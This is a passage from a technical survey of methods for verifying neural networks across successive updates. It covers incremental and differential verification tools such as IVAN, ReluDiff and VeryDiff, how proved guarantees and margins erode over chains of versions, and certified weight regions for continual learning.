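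Cheng and Yan also use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input, to extend a proof to new inputs, but only for the same network. Suppose the allowed outputs run from −10 to 10, the old proof bounds the outputs between 1 and 8, and the Lipschitz constant is 100. If every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, the output can move by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2, so it stays between −1 and 10, which is allowed. Fine-tuning can change the Lipschitz constant, so applying this argument to a new version takes further work.

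Their experiment used a real but short chain of versions. They fine-tuned the network that steers their small vehicle four times, each time starting from the previous version, and verified the layers after the convolutional ones. All four new versions passed. The checks took 38, 4, 5 and 9 percent of the original time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks in each case. The 38 percent came from a network that was already quick to verify. The results include only verdicts and times, so they don't show whether the outputs moved toward the limit over the four updates.

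Later work turned stored layer sets into "templates". A template is a set of values at a middle layer that are known to lead only to allowed outputs. When the verifier gets a new question, it computes the possible values at that layer. If they all lie inside the template, it can skip the remaining layers.

How much this saves depends mainly on how often the template fits. In the cost model of Das and colleagues, the speedup is

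1 / (1 + overhead − ρ · (L − k) / L)

where L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the template, ρ is the share of questions that fit inside it, and the overhead is the cost of making and searching templates as a fraction of the normal time. Take a seven-layer network with a template at layer 2 and an overhead of 5 percent. If 80 percent of questions fit, verification is about 2.1 times as fast. If none fit, it is about 5 percent slower. A template at layer 6 with the same 80 percent share gives only a 7 percent gain, because little work remains to skip.

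Das and colleagues also explain why templates sometimes never fit. A ReLU is stable for a question if the verifier can tell whether its input is positive or negative, and uncertain otherwise. A template has to treat a ReLU as uncertain if that ReLU is uncertain for any question the template covers. When different questions make different ReLUs uncertain, a template that covers them all becomes too loose to prove anything. Templates generally fitted least often in early layers and in networks trained without special methods for provable robustness. Uncertain ReLUs don't explain every failure, because in the CIFAR10 networks trained without such methods, templates rarely fitted even though a high share of the ReLUs in early layers stayed stable across questions.

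Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, tries out templates on 200 sample questions per image, then chooses which layers to put them at, or uses none if they are unlikely to help. In tests with 750,000 questions per network, it was on average 1.13 times as fast as an existing method that always puts templates at the same layers. (They give 1.3 in their conference abstract.) In settings where templates were no use, the existing method slowed verification by 10 percent on average and FastCert by 1.6 percent. The study shows when proof sharing fails, but each question concerned changes to a chosen set of pixels in a single image, with the network held fixed, so the speedups don't measure how long it takes to check a new version.

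### Reusing conclusions about one network

IVAN has to recompute every bound because the weights have changed. If the network stays the same, a verifier can reuse some of its earlier conclusions directly. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) added this kind of reuse to Marabou, a widely used verifier, in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*.

When Marabou proves that no violation can occur with, say, ReLU 1 active and ReLU 3 inactive, it records that combination as a conflict. In later searches, a logic solver rules out any case that contains a recorded conflict. This is valid only if the later question concerns the same network and is narrower than the earlier one, with a smaller set of inputs, a smaller set of forbidden outputs, or both. If no violation exists in the larger set, none exists in the smaller one. This argument fails if the weights change, because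 a combination that allowed no violation in the old network may allow one in the new network.

The researchers used the method to find how far they could perturb an image before its classification changed, which takes a series of checks at smaller and larger perturbations. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35x speedup. The speedup was larger, 1.92x, for a network used to certify a spacecraft docking controller, where the verifier repeatedly divided the input region into smaller parts. Each part lies within the region it came from, so every recorded conflict still applies.

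### The same verdicts, sooner

Given enough time, IVAN reaches the same verdict as a complete verifier that starts from scratch. On the controller chain, it would pass versions 0 to 10 and reject version 11, just as before. The developer would save computing time but learn no more from the verdicts about the shrinking margin.

The saving still matters because it could lead developers to verify versions they would otherwise only test, which would better protect the whole chain of versions against violations. Ugare and colleagues argue that developers rely on test accuracy partly because complete verification has to start again after every small change. The gain in scale is modest, however, because each additional ReLU that needs splitting doubles the work in the worst case. A 2.4-fold speedup would then allow about one more split ReLU in the same time.

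Faster checking could also bring a chain to the edge sooner. Developers who can check more candidates per day can retry more often, and retrying favours versions near the edge when training already produces candidates there. Faster checking can also complete proofs that would otherwise time out. IVAN proved two properties, in 90.6 and 95.8 seconds, that the ordinary verifier could not settle within its 100-second time limit. A developer who releases only proven versions could now accept those networks instead of rejecting them. Properties with small margins tend to need tighter bounds and more splits, so some of the newly accepted versions are probably close to the edge. No experiment here measured either effect on a chain.

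### Whether the leaf bounds could record the margin

IVAN's saved tree gives a proven lower bound on the margin as well as a verdict. Each leaf has a lower bound on C·f(x) for its own case, and the leaves together cover X, so the lowest leaf bound holds for all of X. If the five leaves have bounds of 6, 4, 3, 2 and 0.5, the margin is at least 0.5. IVAN already uses the stored bounds to score splits, so a developer could keep the lowest one for each version with almost no extra work.

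The method's designers did not test using these numbers to track a chain of versions; that use is inferred from how the method works. The closest evidence comes from Olive, which relies partly on the stored bounds for its ranking. Olive's success on unsafe networks suggests that low bounds in one version help predict where the next will fail. But the ranking also uses depth, and the experiments compared pairs of networks, not the trend over several versions.

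The main difficulty is that a leaf bound describes the simplified network. The first bound in IVAN's toy example was −7 even though the real margin was not negative. Splitting reduces such errors but doesn't always remove them. Because the verifier stops splitting a case as soon as its bound reaches zero, the stored bound may also be far below the true minimum. Pruning merges cases, which usually loosens the bounds, so the lowest bound can fall from one version to the next while the margin stays the same.

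Using the same unpruned tree and the same analyzer for every version would remove some of this variation. The developer could also run each network on many inputs and record the lowest value of C·f(x). The margin can't be higher than that value, so it lies between the analyzer's lower bound and the recorded value. If this range is 0.5 to 1.2 for one version and 0.1 to 0.4 for the next, the margin has fallen. If the ranges overlap, the developer can keep splitting the leaves with the lowest bounds until the ranges separate or time runs out.

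Reusing Marabou's conflicts could reduce the computation needed for direct measurement. For version 5 of the controller, a verifier could check whether the speed can exceed 85, then 90, then 95, then 100. Each check forbids a smaller set of outputs than the last, so every recorded conflict remains valid for the next one. The lowest limit the verifier can prove is roughly the top speed. The theory of Elsaleh and colleagues covers this kind of narrowing, but their experiments narrowed only the inputs.

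Cheng and Yan's layer sets could also keep the margin from falling below a chosen minimum. In their example, the old outputs lie between 1 and 8 and the limit is 10. Their check allows a new version's outputs to reach 10. If the developer instead required every new version to keep its outputs between 1 and 8, each version that passed would have a margin of at least 2. This stricter check would, however, reject some versions that meet the written specification.

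## Comparing two versions directly: from ReluDiff to VeryDiff

IVAN checks each new version against the specification, and any information it gives about how much the version has changed is a by-product. Differential verification compares two networks directly by bounding how much their outputs can differ on the same input from X.

### Why subtracting output ranges fails

An ordinary verifier can compute each network's output range, but subtracting one range from the other gives a loose bound on the change between versions, because the ranges don't record which outputs belong to the same input. For versions 0 and 1 of the speed controller, the ranges are 0 to 80 and 0 to 82, so subtraction gives a change in speed of anywhere from −80 to 82. Those extremes pair one version's top speed with a speed of zero from the other. The true change is 82x − 80x = 2x, which lies between 0 and 2. Even two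 copies of version 0, which never differ, would get a bound of −80 to 80.

For the controller, the 80x cancels, so a little algebra solves the problem. ReLUs make this harder. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) shows why with two tiny networks that compute ReLU(2.1x) and ReLU(2x) for x between −1 and 1. Neither function is a straight line over that range. A verifier that replaces each function with its range of outputs gets 0 to 2.1 and 0 to 2, so it bounds the difference between −2 and 2.1, when the true range is 0 to 0.1.

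A developer could also join the two networks into one larger network that outputs their difference. But an ordinary verifier approximates the ReLUs in each half separately, so it loses most of the information about how the halves are related. To test this, Paulsen and colleagues joined a network to an exact copy of itself. Of two existing verifiers, ReluVal ran for several hours without proving that the outputs matched, and DeepPoly could not prove it however long it ran. ReluDiff proved it in less than a second.

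### Carrying the difference through the layers

ReluDiff pairs each neuron in the old network with its counterpart in the new one and tracks the gap between their values. The gap is zero at the inputs, since both networks receive the same ones. Each connection to a neuron in the next layer then contributes

(gap so far × new weight) + (old value × change in weight)

The first term carries forward differences from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of changing this weight. The verifier adds up the contributions and computes how the ReLU affects the total.

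Suppose x1 lies between 4 and 6 and x2 between 1 and 5. A network has two hidden neurons, a and b, and its output is a − b. An update rounds the weights of the hidden neurons to whole numbers. (The hidden neurons come from an example in the ReluDiff paper, with a simpler output.)

| Neuron | Old value before the ReLU | New value before the ReLU | Gap before the ReLU | Gap after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
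| a | 1.9x1 − 2.1x2 | 2x1 − 2x2 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0 to 1.1 |
| b | 1.1x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | −0.6 to −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.4 |

Both of a's weights rise by 0.1, so its gap before the ReLU is 0.1x1 + 0.1x2. Only one of b's weights changes, so b's gap is −0.1x1. The ReLU doesn't change b's gap because b is positive in both versions. The value entering a's ReLU can be positive or negative, but it is always higher in the new version. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart, so a's gap after the ReLU is between 0 and 1.1.

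The output weights haven't changed, so the verifier only has to subtract b's gap from a's. The new output is between 0.4 and 1.7 higher than the old one. These bounds happen to be exact, because the output rises by 0.4 when x1 = 4 and x2 = 5, and by 1.7 when x1 = 6 and x2 = 5. Subtracting separately computed ranges would give a range of −14.9 to 16.6.

If the update had also raised a's output weight from 1 to 1.1, the second term would matter too. The old value of a is at most 9.3, so the change in weight could add as much as 0.93. The larger weight would also slightly increase the effect of a's gap, and the upper bound would rise from 1.7 to 2.74.

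When a bound is too loose, ReluDiff halves the range of one input and repeats the calculation on each half. It picks an input whose influence on the output differs between the two networks, because an input with a large influence on both may contribute nothing to the difference.

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks with 300 to 4,096 hidden neurons, comparing each with a copy whose weights they had cut from 32 to 16 bits. ReluDiff proved the required bound in 745 of 842 problems, while neither of the two other tools tested proved more than 413. On one property checked across 42 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, ReluDiff finished in under 50 seconds, while ReluVal took more than six hours. On the largest network, when every pixel of a digit image could change by 3 out of 255 grey levels, ReluDiff proved the bound for only 22 of 100 images, and the other tools proved it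 for none.

### What NeuroDiff added

When a ReLU's input could have either sign, ReluDiff often replaces the gap with a fixed lower and upper bound. This discards the gap's relationship to the inputs, which might have allowed errors to cancel in a later layer. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) keeps some of that relationship by using sloping bounds, called convex approximations.

In one example, x1 and x2 lie between −2 and 2, and a neuron's gap before the ReLU is 0.1x1 − 0.1x2. ReluDiff records only that the gap after the ReLU lies between −0.4 and 0.4. NeuroDiff bounds it between 0.05x1 − 0.05x2 − 0.2 and 0.05x1 − 0.05x2 + 0.2. At x1 = −2 and x2 = 2, NeuroDiff's upper bound is 0, while ReluDiff's is 0.4.

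NeuroDiff also represents the gaps of some hidden neurons as separate variables. If a later layer adds and subtracts the same variable, the two terms can cancel, even though the gap's exact size is unknown. The table shows the bounds on the output difference for the whole example network.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting separate bounds | −21.83 | 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 | 2.56 |
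| Sloping bounds only | −1.97 | 1.42 |
| Sloping bounds and named gaps | −1.65 | 1.18 |

The two techniques work much better together than alone. On the largest digit network, with pixel changes of up to 8 grey levels, the average bound from an improved ReluDiff was 3.80 before any splitting. Named gaps alone reduced this to 3.77, sloping bounds alone to 2.39, and the two together to 1.30. The networks were the same throughout, so the reduction comes from a better proof rather than a smaller update.

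### VeryDiff and three kinds of equivalence

In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) track the gap with zonotopes. A zonotope is a set of points described by a centre and a list of directions, each multiplied by a variable between −1 and 1. For example, an input between 0 and 1 is 0.5 + 0.5s, where s is the variable. Multiplying by weights and adding biases only changes the centre and the directions, so the description stays exact. If a ReLU's input could have either sign, the verifier approximates the output with a straight line and adds a variable for the possible error.

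VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between them. All three use the same input variables, so the verifier tracks which outputs come from the same input. For two identical networks, the third zonotope starts at zero and stays there.

Teuber and colleagues use VeryDiff to check three properties, which differ in what they allow an update to change.

Two versions are **ε-equivalent** if no output differs by more than ε for any input in X. The verifier can check this directly from the zonotope for the gap between their outputs.

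Two networks are **top-1 equivalent** on X if they give their highest score to the same class for every input in X. Neither this property nor ε-equivalence implies the other. If the scores for stop and yield change from 5.1 and 5.0 to 5.0 and 5.1, each moves by 0.1, but the prediction changes. If they change from 10 and 0 to 2 and 0, the prediction stays the same although one score has moved by 8.

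**Confidence-based equivalence.** The new network has to agree with the old one only where the old one is confident. Classifiers commonly turn scores into confidences that add up to 1 with a function called softmax. The developer picks a threshold p of at least 0.5, and the new network must predict the same class wherever the old network's confidence is p or higher. (The paper writes the threshold as δ and calls the property δ-Top-1 equivalence.)

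Tracking the gap does not help with top-1 equivalence. Suppose the verifier can prove only that stop led yield by at least 0 in the old network, and that the update may have reduced the lead by 0.1. The new lead could be −0.1, so the prediction could have changed. The confidence threshold solves this by guaranteeing a positive lead in the old network. If the old network's confidence is at least p, its top score leads every other by at least ln(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.9, this is about 2.2, so an update that reduces the lead by less than that cannot change the prediction.

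The experiments are consistent with this argument. On digit networks that Teuber and colleagues had pruned and then trained further, tracking the gap raised the number of ε-equivalence proofs from 106 to 484. It slightly reduced the number of top-1 proofs, from 1,433 to 1,401, because computing the gap took time that the verifier could have used to split the inputs.

VeryDiff also proved more problems than two other tools. For a digit-recognition network with 200 hidden neurons and a copy missing 5 percent of its neurons, VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 352 of 701 problems. α,β-CROWN, the leading general-purpose verifier, proved 175 but found more counterexamples, 110 to VeryDiff's 62. In a separate comparison on a slightly different property, VeryDiff proved 457 problems on digit-recognition networks and NeuroDiff proved 410.

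Confidence-based equivalence was much harder to prove. The researchers pruned and retrained small networks for classifying particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, then posed 1,600 problems with various thresholds and input ranges. VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77 and found counterexamples in 1,427, while α,β-CROWN proved equivalence in 18. Some failures were expected, since pruning had cut the accuracy of several networks from about 75 percent to below 50. But the result also shows that an update can often change even confident predictions somewhere in a large input region.

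Tracking the gap between two versions helps less as updates get larger. On small networks that classify rice grains, the advantage was greatest when the total weight difference was below 100, and it shrank as the networks got deeper. A bound between neighbouring versions is therefore usually easier to prove than one between the first version and a distant successor, which matters when choosing the reference version.

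These proofs mostly assume exact arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues note that no available equivalence verifier fully accounts for the rounding errors a network makes when it runs, so they left out the 16-bit networks that Paulsen and colleagues had used. A proven bound on the difference between two versions deserves little trust if it is close to the size of these errors.

### Work since VeryDiff

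A proof of ε-equivalence fails if the two networks' outputs differ by more than ε on even one input in X. Li, Song and Li (2026) consider this too strict for compressed networks, because it treats a network that differs too much on 0.5 percent of inputs the same as one that differs too much on 10 percent. *SimCert* instead requires the outputs to stay within ε of each other on at least a share γ of the inputs.

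SimCert first computes sloping bounds on the gap, then uses a statistical inequality to bound how often the gap exceeds ε. Earlier methods used an inequality based only on the range of the inputs, while SimCert's also uses the variance of the bounds, which is usually small when two networks are similar. In an example with one input variable, this raises the share of inputs guaranteed to have a gap within ε from 13.9 to 23.6 percent. Both figures are very cautious, since a direct calculation from the same sloping bounds gives about 78 percent, but that calculation is much harder with hundreds of input variables.

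*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) builds on VeryDiff to compare a single network's outputs on two slightly different inputs. The resulting tool handles networks with a layer of 500 ReLUs, while the previous method for this problem reached 15.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) adds branch and bound to such comparisons, but splits on the gap between paired neurons instead of on each neuron separately. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, splitting on the gap solved 67 problems, while splitting individual neurons solved at most 12. Splitting on the gap did worse on colour photographs when the two inputs were very close together, solving 5 problems compared with 16. If the same holds for comparisons between versions, the technique may help least with small updates, but the experiments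 did not test this.

### Which guarantees survive a chain of updates

All these experiments compare pairs of networks. The definitions of the guarantees determine what they imply for a longer chain of versions, provided every comparison covers the same set of inputs X.

Exact top-1 equivalence is transitive. If each version predicts the same class as the one before it for every image in X, and f0 predicts stop for all of them, then every later version does too. The margin of stop over yield could still shrink from 5 to 0.001 without changing any prediction. Exact equivalence is also too strict for many updates, since developers often retrain a model to change some of its predictions.

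ε-equivalence does not carry over with the same ε. The total change in an output is the sum of the changes at each step, so by the triangle inequality

|fk(x) − f0(x)| ≤ |f1(x) − f0(x)| + … + |fk(x) − fk−1(x)| ≤ kε

The total can reach kε if all k updates move the output in the same direction. Each version of the speed controller is ε-equivalent to the previous one with ε = 2, but ten updates raise the top speed by 20. The eleventh update passes the equivalence check but breaks the specification. Scores in the aircraft networks normally run from −0.5 to 0.5, so ten updates that each satisfy ε = 0.05 could move a score by half that range.

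SimCert's guarantee weakens over successive updates, as the bound on the total change grows and the share of inputs it covers shrinks. Suppose each update keeps the change within ε on at least 99 percent of inputs. The inputs that exceed ε may differ each time, so after ten updates the guarantee is only that the total change stays within 10ε on at least 90 percent of inputs.

**Confidence-based equivalence does not carry over either.** It requires the new version to keep the old prediction but not the old confidence. Suppose p = 0.9 and the confidences for one image change as follows.

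| Version | Stop | Yield | Does the next version have to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes |
| f1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | No |
| f2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | No |

The first update passes because f1 still predicts stop. The second passes because f1's confidence is below 0.9, so the check doesn't apply. Both updates pass, even though f2 predicts yield for an image that f0 confidently classified as stop.

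One remedy is to require f1 to remain at least 90 percent confident wherever f0 was. The next check then covers all the same inputs, and the guarantee carries over. Another is to compare every version with f0 directly.

A bound on how much the scores change per update also guarantees that a prediction will stay the same for a known number of updates. If no score changes by more than 0.1 per update, the lead of one score over another falls by at most 0.2 each time. An input with 90 percent confidence starts with a lead of about 2.197, so its prediction cannot change in the first ten updates. Eleven updates could reduce the lead by 2.2, just enough to change the prediction.

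### Proving the new version safe from the old margin

A developer who knows the old margin can carry the old safety result over to a new version once differential verification supplies a bound on the change. If version t has margin m and the update changes C·f(x) by at most ε, then for every x in X

C·ft+1(x) = C·ft(x) + C·(ft+1(x) − ft(x)) ≥ m − ε

The new margin is therefore at least m − ε, and if ε is smaller than m, the new version needs no fresh proof.

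Here ε limits the change in the quantity that the specification constrains. If the specification compares two scores and each can change by up to ε, their difference can change by up to 2ε, so the new margin is at least m − 2ε. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the same argument to go from a smaller, pruned network back to the original. It verifies the pruned network and applies the result to the original if the pruned network's bound is greater than 2τ, where τ is the most that any output can differ between the two.

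Knowing the direction of the change can strengthen the guarantee. In the two-neuron example, the output rises by between 0.4 and 1.7, so the margin below an upper limit could shrink by as much as 1.7, but the margin above a lower limit grows by at least 0.4. A developer who keeps only the largest absolute change, 1.7, would have to assume that the margin above a lower limit could also shrink by that much.

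SimCert's guarantee cannot replace ε here, because the margin depends on the worst input in X, and that input may be among the few on which the change exceeds ε.

If every update in a chain has the same bound ε, the guaranteed margin after k updates is m − kε. For the speed controller, with m = 20 and ε = 2, this guarantee equals the true margin at every version. It reaches 0 at version 10, so the argument cannot prove version 11 safe. Unlike the row of identical passes, a record of the guaranteed margins would show the developer from the first update that the margin might be running out.

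Tighter bounds let the same margin cover more updates. For one update, NeuroDiff proved an average bound of 1.30, and the improved ReluDiff proved one of 3.80. If a specification limits one output and the margin is 4, the margin would cover three such updates with NeuroDiff's bound but only one with the improved ReluDiff's.

A loose bound can also reduce the guaranteed margin to 0 while the true margin is still large. Suppose each update raises the controller's top speed by 0.5, but the verifier can prove only that the change is at most 2. After ten updates the guaranteed margin is 0, although the true margin is 15. Measuring the margin again recovers what was lost to the loose bounds, so the guarantee rises to 15, enough for seven more updates. In the original chain, where each update does add 2, a new measurement at version 10 still gives 0 because the updates have used the whole margin.

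## Certifying a region of parameters before the update: Provably Safe Model Updates and SafeAdapt

Differential verification can bound an update only after training has produced it. A developer who expects many updates would save more work by finding out in advance which ones are safe. The methods for doing this come from continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another, usually without access to the data from earlier tasks.

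Training on a new task tends to destroy what a network learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, give the example of a car that trains on summer roads and must not forget how to drive in snow. In one of their experiments, networks learned to recognize the ten handwritten digits in five successive pairs. After the fifth pair, a network trained the ordinary way had 19 percent accuracy across all ten digits, about what it would score by recognizing only the last pair. A network trained on all ten digits at once reached 98 percent.

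A common remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and penalizes changes to it. Training then minimizes

new-task loss + λ · Σ Fi · (wi − wi*)²

where wi* is the old value of weight i, Fi is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. EWC discourages forgetting but cannot rule it out, because a large enough gain on the new task outweighs the penalty. In the ten-digit experiment, EWC also ended at 19 percent.

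In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead set a hard limit on parameter changes. They compute a region of parameter values around the current model and prove that every model in the region meets the specification. The proof covers any later version inside the region, whatever data or training method produced it. The developer can check a new version just by comparing each parameter with a lower and an upper bound, without a verifier or the old task's data.

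### Locally invariant domains

Let θ be the current parameters, and let φ(θ, x, y) score the model's output on an input x with correct answer y, with lower scores being better. A locally invariant domain (LID) is a connected region T of parameter values that contains θ and satisfies

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

where the average runs over all the inputs that the old task might produce. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and δ is 0.1, every model in T has an accuracy of at least 90 percent on the old task. A LID is therefore a certified part of the envelope. This specification concerns an average, however, so unlike the specifications in the previous sections it allows a model to fail on individual inputs.

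An update method that always stays inside T is safe for every possible training set, including one an attacker has chosen to do as much damage as possible. The starting model must therefore meet the specification too, since an empty training set would leave it unchanged. The definition doesn't require the model to learn anything new, so a region that contains only θ is a valid LID. That region forbids every update, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest region they can certify.

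### A box around two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, its score on some input is w1 + 2·w2, and the specification requires a score of at least 1.5. At w = (1, 0.5) the score is 2, so the margin is 0.5. If each weight may move by up to r in either direction, the lowest possible score is

(1 − r) + 2(0.5 − r) = 2 − 3r

which is at least 1.5 as long as r is at most 1/6. The certified box therefore runs from 5/6 to 7/6 for w1 and from 1/3 to 2/3 for w2.

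Training may still produce weights outside the box. Projection then moves each of these weights to the nearest allowed value. For example, the weights (0.5, 0.4) score 1.3 and break the specification. Projection raises w1 to 5/6, which brings the score to about 1.63.

Projection can also change a proposal that was already safe. The weights (1.4, 0.2) score 1.8, but both are outside the box's limits, so projection moves them to (7/6, 1/3). The box covers only a small part of the envelope, which contains every pair of weights with w1 + 2·w2 ≥ 1.5.

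The two weights can have different ranges. The largest-area box centred on the current weights lets w1 move by up to 1/4 in either direction and w2 by up to 1/8, because w2 has twice the effect on the score. Its area is 0.125, compared with 0.111 for the square.

### How one update can use the whole margin

The lower corner of the square box is (5/6, 1/3), where the score is 5/6 + 2/3 = 1.5, exactly at the limit. The certificate covers the corners as well as the centre, so a single update may move the model there and use up its whole margin, which took the speed controller ten updates.

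What happens next depends on how the developer sets the floor for later versions. If the floor stays at 1.5, no later version can score lower. The next update can leave the model at the corner or move it back into the box.

If the developer instead computes a new box after each update and allows a loss of 0.5 from the latest version, the floor can drop from 1.5 to 1.0 after the first update, to 0.5 after the second and to 0 after the third. Each certificate is correct, but it limits the loss only relative to the previous version, so the floor can keep falling. The same pattern in medical approvals is called bio-creep.

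Recomputing the box does no harm if the floor stays fixed, and it can give later updates more room. Suppose an update moves the weights to the upper corner, (7/6, 2/3), where the score is 2.5. With the floor still at 1.5, a new box around this version lets each weight move by 1/3, twice as far as before. The developer needs data from the old task to recompute the box.

### Interval bound propagation over weights

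A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and a box in p dimensions has 2^p corners, too many to check. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. Verifiers usually apply it to a range of inputs with fixed weights, but here the input is fixed and each weight has a range.

Suppose an input of 3 reaches a neuron through a weight between 0.9 and 1.1. The neuron's value lies between 2.7 and 3.3, and the ReLU leaves this range unchanged because it is positive. If the next weight lies between −0.6 and −0.4, the product is between −1.98 and −1.08. When a neuron has several inputs, the method adds the lower limits of their products and the upper limits separately.

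At the last layer, every class has a range of possible scores. If the lowest score for the correct class is above the highest score for every other class, all the models in the box classify that example correctly. The share of tested examples that meet this condition is a lower bound on the accuracy of every model in the box on the tested set. The calculation takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally.

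The floor can be too low even when the range for each example is exact. Suppose models at one end of a weight's range misclassify one image, and models at the other end misclassify a different image. The method counts both images as possible errors, although no single model gets both wrong.

### Searching for a large and useful box

To find a large box, the researchers adjust its limits to increase

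size of the box + λ · (δ − upper bound on the average of φ)

and adjust λ much as PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its penalty, raising it when the bound exceeds δ and lowering it when the bound is below δ.

This search needs a measure that changes smoothly with the weights, but accuracy jumps whenever a prediction changes. The researchers therefore use the probability that the network gives to the correct class during the search, then certify the finished box using accuracy itself.

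A larger box isn't always more useful. In one search, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task appeared early. The box apparently grew by widening the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output, while almost freezing the weights that mattered for the next task. The researchers therefore save several boxes during the search and certify each one. They project an update onto the nearest box or onto the one that gives the best performance. Since every box contains the current parameters, the boxes together also form a LID.

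Data from the next task can help much more. In a digit experiment, the researchers knew the next task and used a small sample from it to decide which weights should have the most room to change. Accuracy on the second task rose from 20 percent with an ordinary box to 73 percent, though results varied widely between runs. Without the sample, the best similar adjustment reached 39 percent. The certificate covers updates of every kind, but the model may learn little from an update unless the developer had a good idea of its purpose beforehand.

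### Several tasks and InterContiNet

Wołczyk and colleagues had already used boxes of weights in their method InterContiNet. After each task, the method starts with the widest box that fits inside the previous one and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy on the new task reaches a chosen share of the current accuracy. If the network reaches 95.3 percent on the first task and the share is 95 percent, all later versions are guaranteed at least 0.95 × 95.3 = 90.5 percent on that task's training examples, because every later box lies inside the first.

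Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a separate box for each task and keep the region where all the boxes overlap. Finding the overlap is NP-hard for regions of arbitrary shape, but for boxes it only requires taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each weight.

In the two-weight example, suppose the box for a second task allows w1 to range from 0.9 to 1.3 and w2 from 0.5 to 0.7. The overlap with the first box runs from 0.9 to 7/6 for w1 and from 0.5 to 2/3 for w2. Learning the second task has therefore raised the guaranteed minimum score on the first task's input from 1.5 to 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.9.

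The overlap can never grow from one task to the next, so it may eventually become too small for the network to learn a new task. The procedure stops if the network cannot reach the required accuracy on a new task inside the overlap. In tests with 20 tasks, InterContiNet could still learn new tasks at the end, but its accuracy was only similar to that of other methods that limit weight changes.

### From a sample to the whole task

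The interval calculation gives a floor for a particular set of examples. Accuracy on the task as a whole may be lower, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract a correction based on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. For N independent examples and an error probability of β, the correction is

√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the correction is about 1.2 percentage points, so a box with a floor of 91.2 percent on the sample has a floor of about 90 percent on the task. The correction grows to 3.9 points with 1,000 examples and 8.7 points with 200.

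Testing each version separately adds another chance of error with every test. The certificate avoids this because an example counts as correct only if every model in the box classifies it correctly, so applying the inequality once covers the whole box. If the certificate has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, that chance stays the same whether the developer later releases one version from the box or a hundred. Each new task, however, adds its own chance of error.

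The argument holds only if the sample played no part in choosing the box. Otherwise, the search may have fitted the box to quirks of those examples. In the published pseudocode, training and the box search use the same data, so a developer who wants the stated confidence needs to keep a separate sample for the final certificate. InterContiNet makes no correction of this kind and computes its guarantees on the training data.

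### Certified floors and measured accuracy

Split-MNIST, the standard test for these methods, divides the ten digits into five pairs that the network learns in turn. It has three versions. In the easiest, the network is given the pair that each image comes from. In another, it only has to classify the digit as odd or even. In the hardest, it has to identify the digit from among all those it has seen so far.

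In the hardest version, InterContiNet averaged 41 percent accuracy, compared with 19 percent for EWC and 49 percent for learning without forgetting, which trains the new network to match the old one's outputs. In the odd-or-even version, InterContiNet and EWC were nearly equal, at 78 and 77 percent.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer on Split-MNIST, and repeated the experiment 100 times. Every layer could change. In the two harder versions, accuracy fell for all methods as the number of tasks grew. The certified method was competitive with the others and retained more accuracy on the first task in the odd-or-even version. It also guaranteed a minimum accuracy that no later update could violate. It took 43 seconds to learn two tasks, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training.

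For Split-CIFAR, which uses small colour photographs, the researchers trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first task and then updated only its final classifier. Their method was more accurate than the others when the network had to tell animals from other things. The minimum accuracy it guaranteed was lower than the accuracy the other methods actually achieved, as expected when comparing a worst case with a measurement. Identifying the exact class remained very hard for every method.

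Measured accuracy can be far higher than the guaranteed floor. When Wołczyk and colleagues tested InterContiNet on images of clothing, they set the guaranteed share to 5 percent, which gave a floor of about 5 percent accuracy on the first task. The measured accuracy stayed above 90 percent throughout training.

This is probably partly because the worst case requires many weights to move in harmful directions at once. If 10,000 weights affect a score equally and each moves to a randomly chosen end of its range, the typical change in the score is 1 percent of the worst case, because most of the moves cancel. But training isn't random, and the robot controller in Scrivens's experiment travelled 95 percent of its safe radius when every step aimed at better performance. High accuracy after a few ordinary updates therefore doesn't show that accuracy would stay far above its floor over a long chain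 of updates with a consistent goal.

### Classifiers on top of language models

The largest models in these experiments were language models that turn text into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left the language models unchanged and trained a single layer on the embeddings to detect hate speech. They certified a box for that layer using its accuracy on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, then updated the layer separately on each of five other datasets.

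The certificates guaranteed useful accuracy on Jigsaw, and the updated classifiers often did well on the new data. Some matched or beat the comparison method, though the constraint sometimes reduced accuracy slightly. A similar experiment started with English reviews and added other languages, and several classifiers performed about as well as one trained with EWC. But the comparison classifier in each experiment used only one embedding model, M2-BERT for hate speech and Voyage-3 for reviews, so when a classifier built on a different model scored higher, better embeddings may have been the reason.

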